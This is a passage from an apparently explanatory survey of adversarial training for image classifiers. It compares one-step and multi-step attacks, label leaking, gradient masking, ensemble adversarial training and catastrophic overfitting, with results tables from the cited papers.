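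For each wrong label, their strongest attack uses a linear approximation to estimate how far the image must move before that label becomes as probable as the true one. It then moves the image toward the label with the shortest estimated distance. Suppose the true label has probability 0.7 and two wrong labels have 0.2 and 0.1. If the gap to the first closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and the gap to the second at a rate of 3, the estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.2, so the attack targets the second label even though it is less probable. With ten classes, the attack takes about ten times as much computation as a step on the loss, so the researchers used it only for testing. It is still a single step, based on slopes at the original image.

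They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with perturbations of ℓ2 size 1.5. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by about 0.054.

| Training of LeNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 99.2% | 48.9% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' method | 99.4% | 90.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 99.3% | 96.3% |

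Huang and colleagues' method was 5.9 percentage points more accurate under attack than the 2014 method. Part of this gain may come from the choice of norm, since they trained and tested with ℓ2 perturbations, while the 2014 method uses an ℓ∞ step. When they tested with perturbations based on the gradient's sign, at the same ℓ2 size, the gain was 1.0 points. On a smaller network without convolutions, the gain under the strongest attack was 2.6 points.

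Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing the output of a hidden layer, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. With this method, the smaller network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 64.6%, compared with 86.2% when they perturbed the images. They found that a small change to the image caused a much larger change in the hidden layer, and left this problem open.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 0.5, and some of the networks used batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network to stabilize training. Huang and colleagues also tested every network on a fixed set of adversarial examples made from an ordinarily trained network. That network was apparently a separate copy of the ordinary network in the table, because the one in the table did much better on the fixed set than on examples made for itself.

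| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Strongest attack | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 41.0% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, batch normalization | 88.7% | 73.8% | 79.3% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' method | 85.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues' method, batch normalization | 88.6% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 86.4% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' method, batch normalization | 89.0% | 75.9% | 86.3% |

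Batch normalization alone raised the undefended network's accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 73.8%, slightly better than the 2014 method achieved without it. When all the networks used batch normalization, the new method was only 2.1 points ahead of ordinary training.

The results on the fixed set suggest that batch normalization did not really make the network robust. Without batch normalization, the ordinary network lost 44.0 points of accuracy to the strongest attack and 8.1 points to the fixed set. With it, the network lost 14.9 points to the strongest attack and 9.4 to the fixed set. If batch normalization had removed most of the adversarial examples, it should probably have helped against both.

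It seems more likely that batch normalization made the network's own gradients a worse guide for a one-step attack, so the attack missed adversarial examples that still existed. This is an inference from the table, and Huang and colleagues don't discuss it. A multi-step attack could have tested it. Without one, the scores of about 75% for the adversarially trained networks were only upper limits on their robust accuracy.

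Shaham and colleagues also began with fixed sets of adversarial examples. They trained a baseline network for each dataset, took test images it classified correctly, perturbed them with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps, and kept the results it misclassified. This gave them 1,203 examples for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. They then retrained each network with their algorithm, once for each norm.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 1,203 examples | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1,712 examples |
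|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Shaham and colleagues chose only examples that the baseline misclassified, so its score of 0% doesn't measure its robustness. A second network with ordinary training would probably have classified some of them correctly, since adversarial examples don't always transfer between networks. The researchers don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 79.96% and 65.01% came from adversarial training.

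The improvement in clean accuracy is easier to interpret. Training with ℓ∞ steps raised accuracy by 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and 0.57 on CIFAR-10, or 24 and 57 more correct images out of 10,000. The researchers concluded that their algorithm acts as a regularizer, in line with the earlier papers.

They then made new FGSM examples for each network at a range of budgets and plotted its accuracy on them. The retrained networks did much better than the baseline. But the ℓ∞ network had also been trained on FGSM examples, and the test included no multi-step attacks.

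Lyu and colleagues tested robustness only against random Gaussian noise, not adversarial attacks. On MNIST with noise of standard deviation 0.3, a maxout network trained with dropout had an error of 2.42%, and adding the gradient penalty reduced it to 1.29%. They also estimated that faint noise would rarely cause an error by chance, so they called the claim that adversarial examples could endanger machine learning "somewhat over cautious". Their estimate doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

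Their main results were for clean accuracy. The ℓ2 penalty lowered a maxout network's test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.78%. The 2014 method reached 0.84% on a network of the same design.

### What the 2017 paper claimed to add

Mądry and colleagues compare their work with the papers by Huang's and Shaham's groups and list three differences.

The first concerns the inner maximization, which the earlier papers described as potentially hard to solve. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times from random points in the norm ball and found that the runs often reached similar losses. They took this as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough for training.

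Second, the earlier papers used one-step attacks, while Mądry and colleagues used a multi-step one. This matters most for large perturbations. They write that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds examples similar to those from PGD.

Their third point is that Shaham and colleagues tested their networks only against FGSM. They cite Shaham and colleagues' reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, which presumably comes from a plot, since the text doesn't give this number. It can't be the true robust accuracy if pixels run from 0 to 1, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform gray. The classifier must give all these gray images one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

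FGSM misses this attack because it moves every pixel by the full budget. With ε = 0.7, a black pixel goes to 0.7 or, if a downward step is clipped to keep the image valid, stays at 0, so it never lands on 0.5. The gray image lies inside the norm ball, but FGSM tries only one of the ball's corners. An accuracy of 70% at this budget therefore shows that FGSM was a weak attack.

The same criticism applies less strongly to Huang and colleagues. They used several attacks and made new examples for each network, but every attack took only one step.

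These differences also suggest why the 2015 papers persuaded fewer people, although this is an inference. Their objective was new in form, but it led to almost the same training procedure as before and modest gains over the 2014 method. Readers could also treat the work as regularization. For example, *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), published two months later, explains the methods of Huang's and Miyato's groups as approximate gradient penalties. A lack of code is a less likely explanation, since Huang's and Shaham's groups both published theirs.

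Mądry and colleagues also measured how network size affects robustness, which the earlier papers had not done. In one MNIST comparison, Huang and colleagues even used networks of different sizes, with 100 units per layer for ordinary training and 500 for their own method. The table shows what each paper contained.

| Paper | Objective | Inner solver | Test of robustness | Study of network capacity |
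|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nøkland | Loss on FGSM examples, with no maximum | One ℓ∞ step | FGSM examples from another network | Three layer widths, for clean error only |
| Lyu and colleagues | Min-max, turned into a gradient penalty | One step, mainly ℓ2 | Gaussian noise | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Min-max | One ℓ2 step | Three one-step attacks on each network, and a fixed set | None |
| Shaham and colleagues | Min-max over uncertainty sets | One ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ step | Fixed sets, and FGSM on each network | None |
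| Mądry and colleagues | Min-max | PGD from a random start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10 | PGD with up to 100 steps and 20 restarts, other white-box attacks, and transfer | Networks of increasing size on MNIST, and two sizes on CIFAR-10 |

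## What happened when adversarial training was tried on ImageNet in 2016?

Until 2016, researchers had tested adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet. Their network became nearly as accurate on images altered by a one-step attack as on clean ones, but a multi-step attack still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. They also found that a network can learn to use an attack's perturbation as a clue to the correct label, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

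### Attacks aimed at the least likely class

FGSM raises the loss for the true label but doesn't choose which wrong label the network gives instead. This matters little on MNIST, where the ten classes are all distinct. ImageNet has many similar classes, including several breeds of sled dog, and an attack that turns one breed into another is not very interesting. In July 2016 the same three researchers had therefore proposed an attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). That class is usually very different from the true one. The one-step version is

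x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the label with the lowest predicted probability for the clean image. The minus sign lowers the loss for that label, which makes the label more probable. The formula doesn't use the true label.

The July paper also introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps of size α:

x₀ = x, and xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)))

The attack computes a new gradient at every step. Clipping then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. The researchers set α to 1/255 and used 10 steps for an ε of 8/255 and 20 steps for 16/255. The iterative least-likely-class attack works the same way but takes each step towards y_LL. Mądry and colleagues later described multi-step FGSM as essentially PGD.

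### How the training worked

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network that labels about 78% of ImageNet's validation images correctly after ordinary training. They used 50 machines, each with a batch of 32 images, for about 150,000 updates. The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, so that many experiments could share the same partly trained network. After that, each machine did the following at every update:

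1. It read 32 training images.
2. It drew a random ε for each of 16 images and altered them with the one-step least-likely-class attack on the current network.
3. It replaced the 16 originals with the altered versions and left the other 16 images clean.
4. It computed the gradient for the update from a weighted average of the losses on all 32.

An adversarial image had a weight of 0.3 and a clean image a weight of 1:

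loss = (Σ clean losses + 0.3 × Σ adversarial losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

The clean images made up 77% of the total weight and the adversarial images 23%. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had weighted the two equally and trained on both versions of each image.

In earlier runs, the researchers had noticed that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to perturbations of that size. They solved this problem by drawing each ε at random from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, cut off at 16/255, so small perturbations were more common than large ones.

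"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" also varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. Raising it from 16 to 32 lowered accuracy on clean images from 77.6% to 76.3%, while accuracy under a one-step attack of size 16/255 barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.8%.

Clean and adversarial images shared a batch because of batch normalization, which the original small networks had not used. During training, batch normalization uses the mean and spread of values across the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. Kurakin and colleagues found that mixed batches were important for successful training but didn't explain why. A likely reason is that separate clean and adversarial batches would have different means and spreads, while at test time the network uses a single set of stored averages.

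Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that mixing clean and adversarial images in training can make a network less robust. They trained a deeper ImageNet network on 30-step attacks with ε = 16/255. When they removed the clean images from training, accuracy under a 2,000-step attack rose from 20.9% to 39.2%. Keeping the clean images but normalizing them separately gave 38.3%, so the lower robustness probably came from normalizing both kinds of image together.

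### Success against one step and failure against many

The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 on the 50,000 validation images, counting only the network's first choice of label. Clean accuracy varies slightly because the researchers tested the iterative attacks at a different point in training.

| Attack | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
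| One-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

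Adversarial training raised accuracy against the one-step attack at 16/255 from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. The network also resisted the other one-step attacks the researchers tried, although it had not trained on them.

The small loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet was new, since adversarial training had improved clean accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the method acts as a regularizer in both cases, and regularizers mainly help networks that overfit. ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their training data, so a regularizer could add more training errors than it prevented on new images. Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training for networks that overfit and for systems that need security, and only the second reason applied to a network like Inception v3 on ImageNet.

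But this robustness didn't extend to iterative attacks. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack with a perturbation size of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every perturbation size.

Even the one-step results suggest that the attack was weak. The trained network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.5% at a perturbation limit of 2/255 to 74.5% at 8/255. Robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The attack at 8/255 must therefore have missed some adversarial examples that the attack at 2/255 found. The main cause in the trained network was gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become a poor guide to the worst perturbation.

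Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but the network did not become robust, and its accuracy on clean images fell significantly. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary, having found that larger networks gained more from one-step training. Iterative training also took more computation, since a 20-step attack needs 20 gradient computations per image instead of one.

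They still hoped that their network would resist black-box attackers. To test how well attacks transfer, they made adversarial examples with ε = 16/255 on each of four ImageNet networks and kept those that fooled the network they were made on. Examples made with FGSM, a one-step attack, fooled another of the networks 47% to 59% of the time, while iterative least-likely-class examples did so 9% to 15% of the time. A black-box attacker would therefore do best with one-step attacks, which adversarial training seemed to stop.

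However, all four networks in that test had been trained without adversarial examples. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested the adversarially trained network and found that one-step examples made on other networks fooled it more often than those made on the network itself.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues got a stranger result when they used FGSM for both training and testing. The network became about ten percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones:

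| Attack in training and testing | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the 87.0% figure can't measure robustness. FGSM at 16/255 increased the number of correctly classified images by at least 5,200 out of 50,000.

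The researchers called the effect label leaking. The FGSM perturbation depends on the true label, and its fixed step of ε per pixel makes it simple and predictable. During training, the network sees these perturbations paired with the labels used to make them, so it can lower its loss by learning which patterns go with which labels, without learning to resist the perturbation.

Suppose the trained network mistakes a photograph of a pig for a dog. If a tester runs FGSM with the true label, "pig", the attack adds a pattern that the network has learned to associate with pigs, and the network answers correctly. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies the adversarial version of an image made with the true label but misclassifies the version made without it.

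They then re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper and found that it leaked labels too. The leak was largest at ε = 0.3, where it affected 79 of the 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed it because attacks caused many more errors than the leak corrected, which kept accuracy under attack below clean accuracy.

### The proposed remedy

Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing robustness with FGSM or other one-step attacks that use the true label, and recommended using the network's own prediction instead. This doesn't change the attack when the network classifies the clean image correctly, but when the network misclassifies it, the perturbation depends on the wrong label and can't reveal the right one. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

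However, predicted labels worked poorly for training. After 90,000 updates, the researchers tested the networks against FGSM at 16/255. Ordinary training gave 36.7% accuracy, and training on FGSM with predicted labels gave only 40.0%. Training on the one-step least-likely-class attack gave 72.2%, and aiming for a random class gave 72.5%. The researchers recommended either of the last two methods.

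Other researchers followed this advice only partly. *PixelDefend* (2017) used predicted labels and a random ε for adversarial training. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) kept FGSM with true labels because it was stronger than the least-likely-class and random-class attacks against both an ordinary network and networks trained on any of the three.

### Leaking without the true label in training

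Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that label leaking can occur even if the training attack never uses the true label. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Kurakin and colleagues' method and the one-step least-likely-class attack. The network correctly classified 92.3% of clean images and 95.2% of images altered by FGSM at 16/255. FGSM used the true label here, but the network had never trained on images made that way. Its accuracy was only 9.2% under the basic iterative method at 4/255.

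Na and colleagues attributed this to the shape of the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at points further along the FGSM direction. Between about 1/255 and 3/255, the two gradients became slightly negatively correlated, so moving further in the original direction tended to lower the loss. An attack that jumps 16 brightness levels can therefore pass over the peak and land where the loss is lower than at the start. Images altered by the least-likely-class attack and by FGSM also had similar gradients, which would explain why training on one affected the other. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training.

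In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) gave more direct evidence that networks respond to the label in the perturbation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, then gave each image a random label and ran FGSM as if that label were true. An ordinary network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time, because the attack pushes the prediction away from that label. A network trained with ε = 16/255 predicted it up to about 90% of the time, and one trained with ε = 8/255 predicted it up to about 40% of the time.

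He and colleagues gradually increased the size of a perturbation on one image. Small perturbations still fooled the network, but near the full ε, the network predicted the label used to create the perturbation. This fits Na and colleagues' account, in which the loss rises and then falls, so the two explanations probably describe the same effect. In 2025, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* proposed removing this label information during training to prevent the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks that can occur in one-step training.

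Multi-step attacks can also leak labels if the defense tries to undo the perturbation. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) describes this problem in tests of defenses for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defenses shift CLIP's internal representation of an image to try to reverse an attack. If CLIP already misclassifies the clean image, an attack based on the true label pushes the representation further from the right class, and the defense can then push it back too far, into that class. With strong enough corrections, measured accuracy under attack reached 85.3%, above CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. The excess disappeared when the researchers counted only images CLIP had classified correctly before the attack.

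## Why did training on one-step attacks give false robustness?

In May 2017, Tramèr and colleagues explained why Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Training on a one-step attack can lower the loss either by making the network resist harmful perturbations or by making the attack fail to find them.

### Two ways to minimize the same loss

One-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max objective with the output of FGSM or a similar attack:

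min over θ of the average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough network can minimize this loss in at least two very different ways. In one solution the network is robust, and no allowed perturbation produces a high loss:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the other, harmful perturbations exist but FGSM misses them:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

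They called the second solution a degenerate minimum. This minimum is possible because FGSM uses the network's own gradient, so every parameter update also changes the attack.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 0.1. The loss is 0.1 at the original image and rises if the pixel gets slightly brighter, so FGSM adds the full 0.1. If the loss there is only 0.05, training has little left to correct on this image, even if subtracting 0.1 would have raised the loss to 3. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the slope at the original image is correct but is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere in the allowed range.

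Label leaking, in which a network infers the true label from the attack's pattern, is a different fault from a degenerate minimum, although a network can have both. At a degenerate minimum, the attack produces weak examples, which should also cause fewer errors in networks that never trained on them. Tramèr and colleagues found this on ImageNet, where an ordinary Inception v4 network misclassified 39.2% of images altered with the gradients of an ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of images altered with those of Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained version.

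### How much weaker the attack became

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much the attack weakened on 1,000 test images. They compared the loss from the one-step least-likely-class attack with the loss from an iterative attack, which they used in place of the unknown maximum. They also compared the directions of the two perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

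| Measure | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of iterative loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of the two perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The figures must be the share of the loss that the one-step attack reached, because the paper treats the drop from 19% to 7% as a deterioration. Its wording for the first figure, "within 19% of the optimum loss", would normally mean reaching at least 81% of it. The true shares could be even lower, because the iterative attack may also have missed the maximum. On a second network, Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

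The gradient grew, which rules out the explanation that the loss had become flat around each image. A flatter loss would have made the gradient shrink. Plots of the loss also showed sharp curvature close to the image.

The same decline appeared on MNIST, where the researchers trained with FGSM and used the network's predicted label to avoid label leaking. The share fell from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network, and from 49% to 16% in a fully connected network whose loss stayed close to linear.

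Masking develops during training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared the losses from FGSM and PGD at ε = 8/255. The two attacks produced similar losses after 4,000 updates, but PGD produced a much higher loss after 60,000. At the end of training, the loss also no longer rose steadily as the FGSM perturbation grew.

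### Attacks that exposed the masking

An attacker with full access to a network can still use examples made on other networks. If these transferred examples cause more errors than a white-box attack, the white-box attack must be failing to find some adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern with the one-step attack at ε = 16/256. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of examples made on itself and 36.3% of those made on Inception v4. Its error on clean images was 22.0%, so the white-box attack added less than five points. An ordinary Inception v3 was much more vulnerable to the white-box attack than to transfer, misclassifying 69.6% of white-box examples and at most 43.8% of transferred ones.

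They also designed a new white-box attack that takes a small random step away from the image before it computes the gradient. Half the budget goes on the random step and half on the gradient step:

x′ = x + (ε/2) sign(z), where z is random normal noise

x_adv = x′ − (ε/2) sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y_LL))

The attack still needs only one gradient. The table compares error rates under this attack, the ordinary one-step attack and a two-step iterative attack, all aimed at the least likely class.

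| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, attacks worked better when their first step was random than when it followed the network's gradient at the original image. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the random step did not work better than the gradient step, but it still raised the error rate sharply.

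However, a random first step doesn't always reveal masking. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues report the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, including a wide network with ten times as many filters in most layers:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
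| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |

The wide network trained on FGSM examples was 95.1% accurate against FGSM but 0.0% accurate against PGD, where the same network with ordinary training did slightly better. PGD with only seven steps also reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The random-step attack revealed almost none of this weakness, but a transfer attack would have revealed it, since FGSM examples made on an ordinary wide network lowered the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%.

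Mądry and colleagues attribute this failure to label leaking, and the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which supports this. But label leaking alone doesn't explain why FGSM misses the adversarial examples that PGD finds, so gradient masking probably occurred too.

### Training on other networks' examples

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. Some of the adversarial examples come from other networks that were trained beforehand and then left unchanged, so updates to the new network can't weaken these examples.

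For each batch, the training program randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones, and replaces half the images with one-step examples made on that network. The researchers tested the resulting networks with five kinds of attack, each transferred from three networks not used in training and from all three combined. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256, and its last column shows the highest error from any of these 20 transferred attacks.

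| Network and training | Clean | White-box one-step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

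A third fixed network barely improved resistance to transfer. The researchers concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied examples added little. Masking also decreased. With three fixed networks, the one-step attack on Inception v3 reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss, close to the 19% for ordinary training.

The Inception ResNet v2 network came first among 70 entries in the first development round of a defense competition at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. It averaged 95.3% accuracy across the submitted attacks, ahead of 89.9% for the runner-up. The organizers had chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without an attack, and the attackers had no access to the defenses.

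The researchers then released the network publicly, so later attackers could target it directly. Another team won the final round, also with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but at least one attack reduced that team's accuracy to 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that randomly altered images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' network.

Ensemble training did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterative attacks and their own random-step attack caused about as many errors as on the earlier adversarially trained Inception v3. They regarded security against black-box attackers as a more achievable goal for systems in use. Mądry and colleagues wanted white-box robustness and judged ensemble training ineffective because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks.

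### One-step training with a random start

Training on the random-step attack looked like another possible remedy. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST, and their network was over 90% accurate against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results from a similar method. They start at a uniformly random point in the norm ball, take one FGSM step and clip the result back into the ball. Tramèr and colleagues' random step had moved every pixel by exactly half the budget, up or down. Over ten runs on MNIST, the older method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, while the new method averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

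On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained for ε = 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

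In this comparison, PGD training was 4.6 percentage points better than their method, which they describe as just as effective. The robustness from their method was still real. For a small MNIST network trained with it, a solver proved that 96.8% of test images had no adversarial example at ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking can't affect such a proof, because the proof doesn't rely on an attack.

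The two 0.00% results come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on one-step attacks becomes reasonably robust, then loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (full passes through the training data). A short PGD test on one training batch after each epoch can detect the collapse in time to stop training. With early stopping, a network trained on FGSM without a random start reached 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy fell to 71.14%.

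### Why robustness suddenly collapses

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by varying the perturbations more. FGSM changes each pixel by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this by pushing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the norm ball, where each pixel also changes by exactly ε. Training on these perturbations gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't necessary.

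They proposed that a random start helps because the random offset and the FGSM step often partly cancel, which shortens the perturbation. With a step of 1.25ε, the typical ℓ2 length is about 89% of FGSM's, equivalent to changing each pixel by 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 45.60% reached with a random start and early stopping.

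A random start therefore only shifts the problem to larger ε. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

They also recorded a collapse during plain FGSM training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point fell from 0.95 to 0.05. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, the network had moved from a partly robust solution to a degenerate one.

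The same collapse happened in a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small pixel changes. When the researchers set it to zero, the similarity between nearby gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes nearby gradients that point in different directions. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

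In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined why further training doesn't repair the network. Pan saved the parameters of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training. In one 100-batch interval, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the parameters stayed robust throughout the collapse.

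Pan then moved the network's parameters in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Pan concludes that training drifts into the collapsed state because the loss does almost nothing to steer it back.

This seems at odds with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw, which should lower the training loss noticeably. Pan's use of label smoothing, which assigns some of the target probability to wrong labels, may explain part of the difference. With label smoothing, even a perfect network has a loss of roughly 1.5, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a larger part of the possible range than it appears.

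Pan also tested a remedy that resets the parameters to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. A stronger one-step method collapsed in half its runs without the reset, but all four runs with it succeeded. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

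Other papers describe the collapse by what the network learns or forgets, so they could be compatible with Pan's account of how its parameters move. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. That comparison fits He and colleagues' finding that FGSM-trained networks respond to the label used to make a perturbation.

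One-step training can now nearly match multi-step training on CIFAR-10. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods under the same conditions, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best one-step method, NuAT, reached 50.1% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for PGD training with averaged parameters. Wong and colleagues' random-start method averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across three runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT fell well behind, reaching only 14.4% compared with 26.9% for the same PGD method.

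## What does the saddle-point formulation say, and how does projected gradient descent solve it?

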